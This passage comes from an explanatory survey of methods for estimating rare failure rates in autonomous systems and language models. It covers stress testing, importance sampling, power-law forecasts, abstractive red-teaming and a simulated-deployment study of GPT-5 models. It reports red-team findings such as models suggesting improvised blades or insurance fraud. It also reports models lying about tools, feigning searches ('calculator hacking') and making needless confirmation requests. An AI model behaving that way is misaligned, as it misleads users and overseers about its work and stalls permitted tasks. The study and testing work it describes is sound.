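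Testers can also include attackers in the distribution itself. If a share η of users are attackers, then

failure rate = (1 − η) × (rate for ordinary users) + η × (rate for attackers).

Suppose ordinary users meet a failure once in 100,000 uses, and one user in 1,000 is an attacker who succeeds half the time. Attackers then cause 98% of all failures. *SCARCE* (2026) uses an adjustable share of attackers to estimate how often a language model will violate its safety policy.

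The share also determines whether a defence is worth using. In *Motivating the Rules*, which he co-wrote, Goodfellow argues that it is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. In his example, a defence that raised the ordinary error rate was worthwhile only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure implies that, for equal numbers of attacked and ordinary inputs, the defence prevented about 13 errors under attack for each error it added in ordinary use.

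### Errors in the estimated probabilities

A penalty matters most for rare inputs, for which a generative model has the least data. A record of 100,000 drives has a 37% chance of missing a situation that arises in one drive in 100,000. No method can learn about a missing situation from the record, as *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) points out for rare rules in general. The model's estimate of that situation's probability then depends entirely on how the model generalises from other situations.

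LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured errors in the probabilities that language models give to sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a language model on web text and treated its output as an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. They then trained other models on a million sentences from this language. These models gave new sentences too little probability, and the error was largest for the rarest sentences. The models also gave too much probability to sentences that the researchers had scrambled by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing words. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimates, but the improvement levelled off.

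A plausibility penalty would make the search discard rare but genuine inputs and keep malformed ones, which is the opposite of what it should do. The models studied were about the size of GPT-2, far smaller than current ones, so the size of the error has probably changed. But *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect the error to shrink slowly. Text contains so many rare phenomena that the additional data used to train a larger model keeps introducing new ones that appear only once.

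A tenfold error in a probability estimate can change which failure a search ranks first. Suppose two crashes have the same failure score of 10, and λ is 0.5. Crash A happens once in 100,000 drives and crash B once in 300,000, so their totals should be 4.2 and 3.7. If the model estimates A's probability as one in a million, A's total drops to 3.1 and B ranks first, although A is three times as common. A tenfold error in one estimate can reverse the order of any two failures whose totals differ by less than 2.3λ.

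Errors can be much larger than tenfold when a test case unfolds over many steps. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that a simulation that ignores even a small correlation between steps may never produce a real failure. As an example of a strong correlation, suppose a gust of wind begins in a given second with probability 0.01 and continues into each following second with probability 0.9. The probability of a gust lasting at least five seconds is about 0.0066. A model that treats the seconds as independent gives 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion, too low by a factor of about 66 million.

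Even an accurate model goes out of date if the environment changes, as when a driving system moves from a dry country to a snowy one. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) describes a method for finding and repairing failures. It lists the method's need for a known distribution as a limitation and suggests extending the method to allow for uncertainty about that distribution. A simple way is to use several plausible models and give each test case the highest probability any of them assigns. If snow has a probability of one in a million under one model and one in a hundred under another, the search uses one in a hundred, which makes the penalty 9.2λ lower than under the first model.

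Testers can also allow for errors when they read the results. If each estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the ratio of two estimates may be wrong by a factor of 100, so testers should treat failures whose totals are within 4.6λ of the highest as tied. Neither precaution helps with situations that all the models miss.

### Realistic inputs with tiny probabilities

Penalising improbable inputs would cause a problem even with a perfect generative model, because a single realistic input can be extremely improbable. *Project* (Roger, 2025), a research proposal, gives the example of a record of an AI agent's work that contains many timestamps precise to the millisecond. If a model can predict everything about each timestamp except its milliseconds, each one has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 20 of them multiply the record's probability by 10^−60. Even if only one real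 record in a million lacked timestamps, a version without them would be about 10^54 times as probable as any particular version with them, so the penalty would strongly favour the rarer kind of record.

Roger argues that looking realistic is also the wrong test. Among 10^60 possible combinations of millisecond values, a search might find one that happens to trigger bad behaviour, as attacks on images do with pixel values. A judge comparing the record with real ones, as in Kissane and colleagues' measure of realism, would probably notice nothing wrong, even though the failure might never occur in use.

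Short prompts have the same problem. Roger showed an older language model, davinci-002, several prompts from AdvBench, a collection of short harmful requests, and measured the probability it gave to another prompt from the collection. That probability was around 2^−30, or about one in a billion. If only that prompt causes a failure, there is about a 0.1% chance that it will appear in a million uses. But a million uses will include about 1,000 failures if one in every 1,000 similar prompts causes one. A tester can't distinguish these cases from the probability of the single prompt, which is the same in both.

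Roger therefore proposes to limit how many inputs a search may choose from, whatever their individual probabilities:

1. Train a model, called SIM, to imitate the inputs of ordinary users.
2. Estimate the number of inputs, N, that the system will receive in use.
3. Take the random seeds from 1 to N. A seed fixes all of SIM's random choices, so each seed produces one particular input.
4. Allow the search to return only inputs from this list.

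If a share f of SIM's inputs cause failures, the chance that the list contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

If SIM is accurate, N real inputs have the same chance of containing a failure. For a million inputs, that chance is 63% if the failure rate f is one in a million and 0.1% if f is one in a billion. A failure on the list is therefore evidence that a similar failure is likely in use. Timestamps no longer cause a problem, because each seed supplies its own timestamp and the search cannot change it.

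A plain list of seeds is hard to search, because a seed's number doesn't indicate what SIM will write, and checking every seed amounts to simulating the whole period of use. Roger suggests splitting the seed. With N at one million, the search could choose one of 1,000 seeds for the first half of an input and one of 1,000 for the second half. A person or a language model could read the 1,000 first halves, pick the ten most promising and try all 1,000 endings for each, which requires 10,000 complete inputs instead of a million. More generally, the search could switch seeds at several points, and testers would count the possible combinations. In a conversation, SIM would write the user's messages and the system under test would write its own replies.

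Splitting makes some failures easier to miss, however, because the million inputs contain only 1,000 different first halves. Suppose a failure depends only on the first half and affects one first half in 100,000. A million real inputs would almost certainly include such a failure, but 1,000 first halves have only a 1% chance of including one. If they do, all 1,000 inputs with that first half fail, so the expected number of failures is the same in both cases.

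Roger's method also assumes that SIM imitates users perfectly, which he calls somewhat unrealistic, so errors about rare inputs remain a problem. The proposal deliberately leaves out attackers, and Roger had not yet tested it. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of query instead of single queries.

### Repeated and unavoidable failures

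Lee and colleagues introduced their likelihood term partly to keep the search from returning crashes that no system could prevent. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search still returned such crashes in a simulated street with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures it found, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to the car. The scenario was based on Koren and colleagues' work, in which the expected behaviour of pedestrians is to keep walking steadily whatever the car does. Walking up to a stopped car therefore probably required only small disturbances, which the search treated as likely.

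Corso and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds driving rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which is designed so that no collisions occur if everyone follows it. The rules set a minimum safe distance based on the speeds and braking power of those involved. For example, a car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 9 metres to stop with the braking power that Corso and colleagues assumed. The rules also specify how each party must respond once a situation becomes dangerous. The modified search counts a collision as a failure only if the car responded improperly for more than a set share of the time.

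In a test with one car and one pedestrian, most of the crashes found by the original search were not the car's fault. With the new rules, the car had responded improperly in every crash, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time. The new definition of failure largely requires this, so the more useful result is that the search could still find such crashes. In one of them, sensor noise caused the car not to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

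The other remedy rewards a failure for differing from those already found. It divides each path into segments and measures the average distance between corresponding segments of two paths. On the street with two cars, a search of the same length again returned 25 failures, but of three types:

| Type of failure | Original search | With reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
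| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Cars come too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

Pedestrians still caused more than half of the failures. Corso and colleagues tested the two remedies separately and left combining them for later work. Both versions kept the likelihood term, so these results support adding other criteria to the penalty but not necessarily removing it.

Lipkis and Agogino are wary of using domain knowledge to guide a search, because testers who look for the failures they expect may miss unknown ones. This criticism applies only partly to the driving rules, which specify who is at fault without predicting where failures will occur. However, a search that relies on these rules will reject any failure they do not cover.

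Lipkis and Agogino also explain that results repeat because a search for the most likely failure has one best answer, so with enough training the top results will all be small variations of it. The same would happen without a penalty, since a search for the most severe failure would also settle on one case and its variations. The problem therefore comes from searching for a single optimum. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) instead trains a diffusion model to sample from the whole distribution of failures.

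Testers can also remove repetition afterwards. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving systems, discards nearly identical failures and groups the rest by type. Its developers set the similarity threshold using about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that an evaluation is biased if it counts failures without considering how similar they are. Despite these problems, testers still use stress testing to find the most likely failure, for example for ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

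### Rare failures that do great harm

A search for the most likely failure can miss the most important one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) notes that failures of such systems can cause loss of life and property. But the standard definition it gives for the most likely failure has no term for severity, so a scratched bumper and a fatal crash count equally if both violate the safety requirement.

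Expected loss, the probability of a failure multiplied by its harm, takes severity into account. Suppose a driverless car has a minor bump once in 100,000 drives, at a cost of $2,000, and a fatal collision once in 50 million drives, which a regulator values at $10 million. The bump is 500 times as likely, but its expected loss is 2 cents per drive, compared with 20 cents for the fatal collision. A search for the most likely failure would return the bump, although the fatal collision has ten times the expected loss.

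This does not count against every penalty. Since

log(p × harm) = log p + log harm,

the penalised objective ranks failures by expected loss if J is the natural logarithm of the harm and λ is 1. A smaller λ gives more weight to severity, and a larger one gives more weight to probability. If J is something else, such as the force of a crash or a judge's rating from 0 to 10, there is no general reason why any value of λ should produce the right ranking.

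Expected loss still depends on p. If the estimate for the fatal collision may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, its expected loss is between 2 cents and $2 per drive. At the lower end, it is no worse than the bump. The uncertainty matters more as the harm grows, because a developer might accept an overlooked bump but not an overlooked catastrophe. Testers could search for catastrophic failures without a penalty and estimate their probability only after finding them. They would have to examine more far-fetched cases, but a mistake in p could not cause the search to miss a catastrophe.

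### Security, reliability and training

Whether these objections matter depends on what the test is for. In a security test, limits based on attackers' abilities and resources should replace a penalty based on ordinary use. Errors in the estimated probability of ordinary inputs then matter much less, and so does the tiny probability of any single input. Attacks can still recur, because fixing one version may leave others open, as KataGo's developers found. Severity also matters more, since an attacker may choose the most harmful failure.

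In a reliability test, testers want to know, among other things, how probable ordinary inputs are, so the threat-model objection applies only to the extent that some users are attackers. The other objections apply in full. Mistaken probabilities can lead engineers to work on the wrong failure, the probability of a single input is a poor guide to how often similar failures will occur, and counting near-identical failures can make a system look worse than it is. Engineers also need to weigh each type of failure by its harm before deciding what to fix first.

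Developers can also use failures as training data. *BLOOM-WILT*, a method that searches for rare misbehaviour in language models, rests on the view that an example is more useful than a probability, because developers can study it and train against it. The exact ranking of failures matters less for training, so moderate errors in p do little harm unless they exclude a whole type of failure. Repetition does more harm, because a system learns little more from 25 versions of the same crash than from one.

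A raw likelihood penalty could also remove timestamps and other realistic detail from the training examples. Roger predicts that training on inputs from his limited lists will generalise much better than training on optimised gibberish. How realistic the examples should be probably depends on how much conditions will change, as it did in Reddy and colleagues' experiments.

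## Estimating how often failures occur in real use

Since the probability of a single input says little about how often similar inputs fail, testers can stop scoring inputs one at a time, as a plausibility penalty does, and estimate the total probability of all the inputs that fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed this problem for language models. They take a model M, a stated distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no test C of the output, and estimate

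the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for a random input x from D.

The result depends on the distribution as much as on the model, so an estimate for ordinary users doesn't apply to attackers.

### Sampling a one-in-a-billion failure

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate is to draw n inputs from D, run the model on each and count the failures. This works for failure rates well above 1/n. With a million samples, the estimate would almost always be zero whether the rate was one in a billion or one in a trillion. If none of the million samples fails, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million. Measuring a one-in-a-billion rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, and therefore around 100 billion samples.

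Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution q, in which failures are common. To correct for the change, it counts each failing input x as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under D and q, and every other input as zero. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under D.

Suppose a car crashes only when three independent faults coincide, each with a probability of one in 1,000, so the crash rate is one in a billion. If q gives each fault a probability of one half, an eighth of the samples crash, and each crash gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 in a billion. The weighted average is again one in a billion, and 1,000 samples give a standard error of about 8% of that rate.

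A poor choice of q can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the car also crashes once in 100 million drives for an unrelated reason, and q does not make those crashes more common. The true rate is then 11 in a billion, but 1,000 samples from q would almost certainly still give about one in a billion, with the same small standard error.

Splitting needs a score for how close an input comes to failure, such as the smallest gap between two cars. Suppose one input in ten reaches a first level of danger, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, with failure at the ninth. The failure rate is then 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The tester draws 1,000 inputs, keeps the 100 or so that reach the first level, alters them at random to get 1,000 inputs at that level, and repeats. About 9,000 runs give a standard error of 28% of the failure rate if the samples are independent. In practice, the altered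 copies resemble one another, so the error is larger. Splitting can also miss failures that don't begin as near misses, because it discards the inputs that lead to them.

### Rare tokens in small models

Wu and Hilton tested such methods on language models with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards. Each input was a string of independently chosen tokens, for example from Python code, and the model "failed" if it picked one particular token next. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference probabilities. For each kind of input, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

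Two of their methods use importance sampling, with gradients to find inputs that make the target token more likely. Another runs the network only on ordinary inputs, without searching for failures. It splits the network's internal activity on each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

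Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination. But importance sampling doesn't work when inputs that cause failures are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given code, yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate, because the codes behave like random numbers.

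Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the ranking depends on how researchers score the errors. For a true probability p and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton's score is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because the methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which testers would not know in practice.

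Parulekar and Liu's score stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting your true best estimate gives the best expected score. Parulekar and Liu also applied splitting to the network's internal activity, and measured how close the network was to producing the target token by that token's lead over the highest-scoring alternative.

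When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate, so auditors looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

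Both studies checked their methods for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but only for single tokens in very small models. At the lower end, the reference value has a standard error of about 48%, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. Parulekar and Liu also warn that their sampler may reach patterns of internal activity that no actual text produces.

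### Whole responses from larger models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied splitting to complete responses. Its method, RareTrap, needs no access to a model's internals. RareTrap uses a second model's token representations to turn 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, then measures how long or repetitive the response is. At each level, it keeps the most extreme tenth of the samples.

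For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were at 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the samples at the last level reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate from 3,700 runs is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

RareTrap's lowest estimates for these commercial models were about 2 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only over the range where they compared RareTrap with plain sampling, for four combinations of model and behaviour. They also stress that the figures are not failure rates in real use. The prompts are strings of tokens that nobody chose for their meaning, and a safety filter blocked 73% of them in the tests of Claude. Changing the second model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

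A language model can also respond differently to the same prompt, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

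These figures depend heavily on the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, because if they were spread evenly over the requests, it could have wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers.

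Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by changing a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They sampled from this unsafe version and used importance sampling to correct for the change. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They compared their estimates with reference values from 10,000 answers per request, so they couldn't check probabilities far below one in 10,000. Even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the failure rate across a whole deployment.

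### Forecasts from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used differences between prompts to forecast failures that a small test doesn't contain. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the share of responses to it that show the behaviour in question. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their forecast assumes that

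−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. This is a power law in the number of prompts, and extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect it.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the probability will be about one in 460 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. The forecast therefore shows a risk of failure in wider use, even though the test itself would not have produced a failure.

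Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked Claude models how to make dangerous substances. They used a power law fitted to 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the power law.

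Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. The deployment sets had up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the test sets, which is still far fewer than billions. The researchers also drew both sets from the same distribution, so they did not test what happens when users change or attackers adapt.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method's forecast is usually too high, which is the safer direction, but can be too low if the test misses a rare group of prompts that often cause failures. For example, suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a group that triggers the behaviour half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing the group, but a deployment of 100,000 would include about ten of its prompts. If the test misses the group, the forecast doesn't account for the failures it causes,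 because the line is fitted only to other prompts.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In two small experiments, a password game and a simulated grid world, this substantially reduced forecast error without making the model worse at its main task. The paper distinguishes methods that lower the true risk from those that make the fitted line more accurate or only correct the reported number.

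### Searching for categories of query

Abstractive red-teaming searches for such groups of prompts directly. Rahn and colleagues describe each category in plain sentences, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One language model, trained on 1.4 million public queries, generates categories, and another writes natural queries within them. A scoring model rates how badly the responses violate a principle, such as that the assistant should not be sexist.

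The search can choose the category but not the wording, which, like Roger's limited list of seeds, stops it from tuning a single prompt until the model fails. One version of the search trains the model that proposes categories. The other repeatedly asks a language model what the worst queries so far have in common. In a comparison on four models, with 102,400 queries per method, both versions found categories on which the models behaved much worse than on those found by random sampling.

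Across seven models and twelve principles, the searches found failures in response to fairly ordinary requests:

- GPT-4.1 Mini recommended improvised blades and lockpicks to people who asked for lists of prison survival tools.
- Claude Sonnet 4 produced sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses.
- Llama 3.1 8B predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a timeline of future technology.
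- Claude Opus 4.1 suggested odometer tampering and insurance fraud as "grey market" car businesses, although the term refers to unofficial but legal trade.

How often users will meet such a failure depends on two rates:

expected failures = number of queries × share in the category × failure rate within it.

If one query in 10 million falls in a category and half of those cause a failure, a billion queries will produce about 50 failures. Rahn and colleagues scored each category on 16 queries and did not estimate how often each category occurs in real use. Some categories are narrow, such as one that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe migrants as a problem, which requires a query in Russian asking for a set number of points about the disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Testers can still look for a category in usage records, and if its share of queries changes, they can update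 the forecast without running the model again.

### OpenAI's simulated deployment

Developers can use records of real conversations to estimate a model's failure rates before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI and reported the results in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took random conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. An automatic grader checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they used the same grader to measure the actual rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

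The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both used realistic prompts, but only the simulation kept them in their natural proportions. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%).

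Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed the test on that content, so the test could not indicate a direction of change. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation scores 20 and Challenging Prompts 16. The simulation was better, but the headline figures come from few cases and exaggerate the gap.

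Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs. The correlation is high largely because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions, and about 0.87 if we assume that GPT-5.2's rates would not change.

The main preregistered test addressed this point. The researchers had stated in advance that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous model's rates would. It did so for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the prediction failed. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

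| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the new rates more accurately than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 cases where behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its errors were often larger than the change itself when behaviour changed little.

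A second preregistered test compared the simulation's rates with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. The simulation was closer to the actual rates for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results. They also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at its actual rates.

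The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so that any remaining differences from real use had to come from the simulated environment. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect a difference in how they generated responses, which they have since fixed.

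Realistic prompts are therefore not enough if the tools around the model behave differently. This mismatch is harder to fix for coding agents, whose actions depend on files and network services. In a separate experiment on OpenAI's internal coding work, another language model imitated the tools. When that model had the original records and code to work from, a judge mistook the simulation for the real record 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%.

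Outside researchers can try a weaker version with public data. Forecasts based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### Failures outside the simulation

The simulation is better evidence about common failures than about rare or new ones. In retrospect, it would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but that behaviour was fairly common. An audit of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit detects everything that occurs at least ten times, this result rules out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, but not rarer ones.

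The sample also left out business customers, programs that call the model directly, and conversations with attached files. Because the earlier messages are fixed, the sample cannot show how users or attackers will adapt to the new model. If a release adds a new tool, old conversations may contain nothing that would lead the model to misuse it.

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, which is a form of importance sampling. If 1% of conversations accounted for 90% of these failures, a million conversations from that 1% would contain about nine. Testers first have to know which conversations are risky, and searches for failures can help. When a search finds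 a dangerous category of query, testers can draw real conversations from that category and weight the results by the category's share of all conversations.
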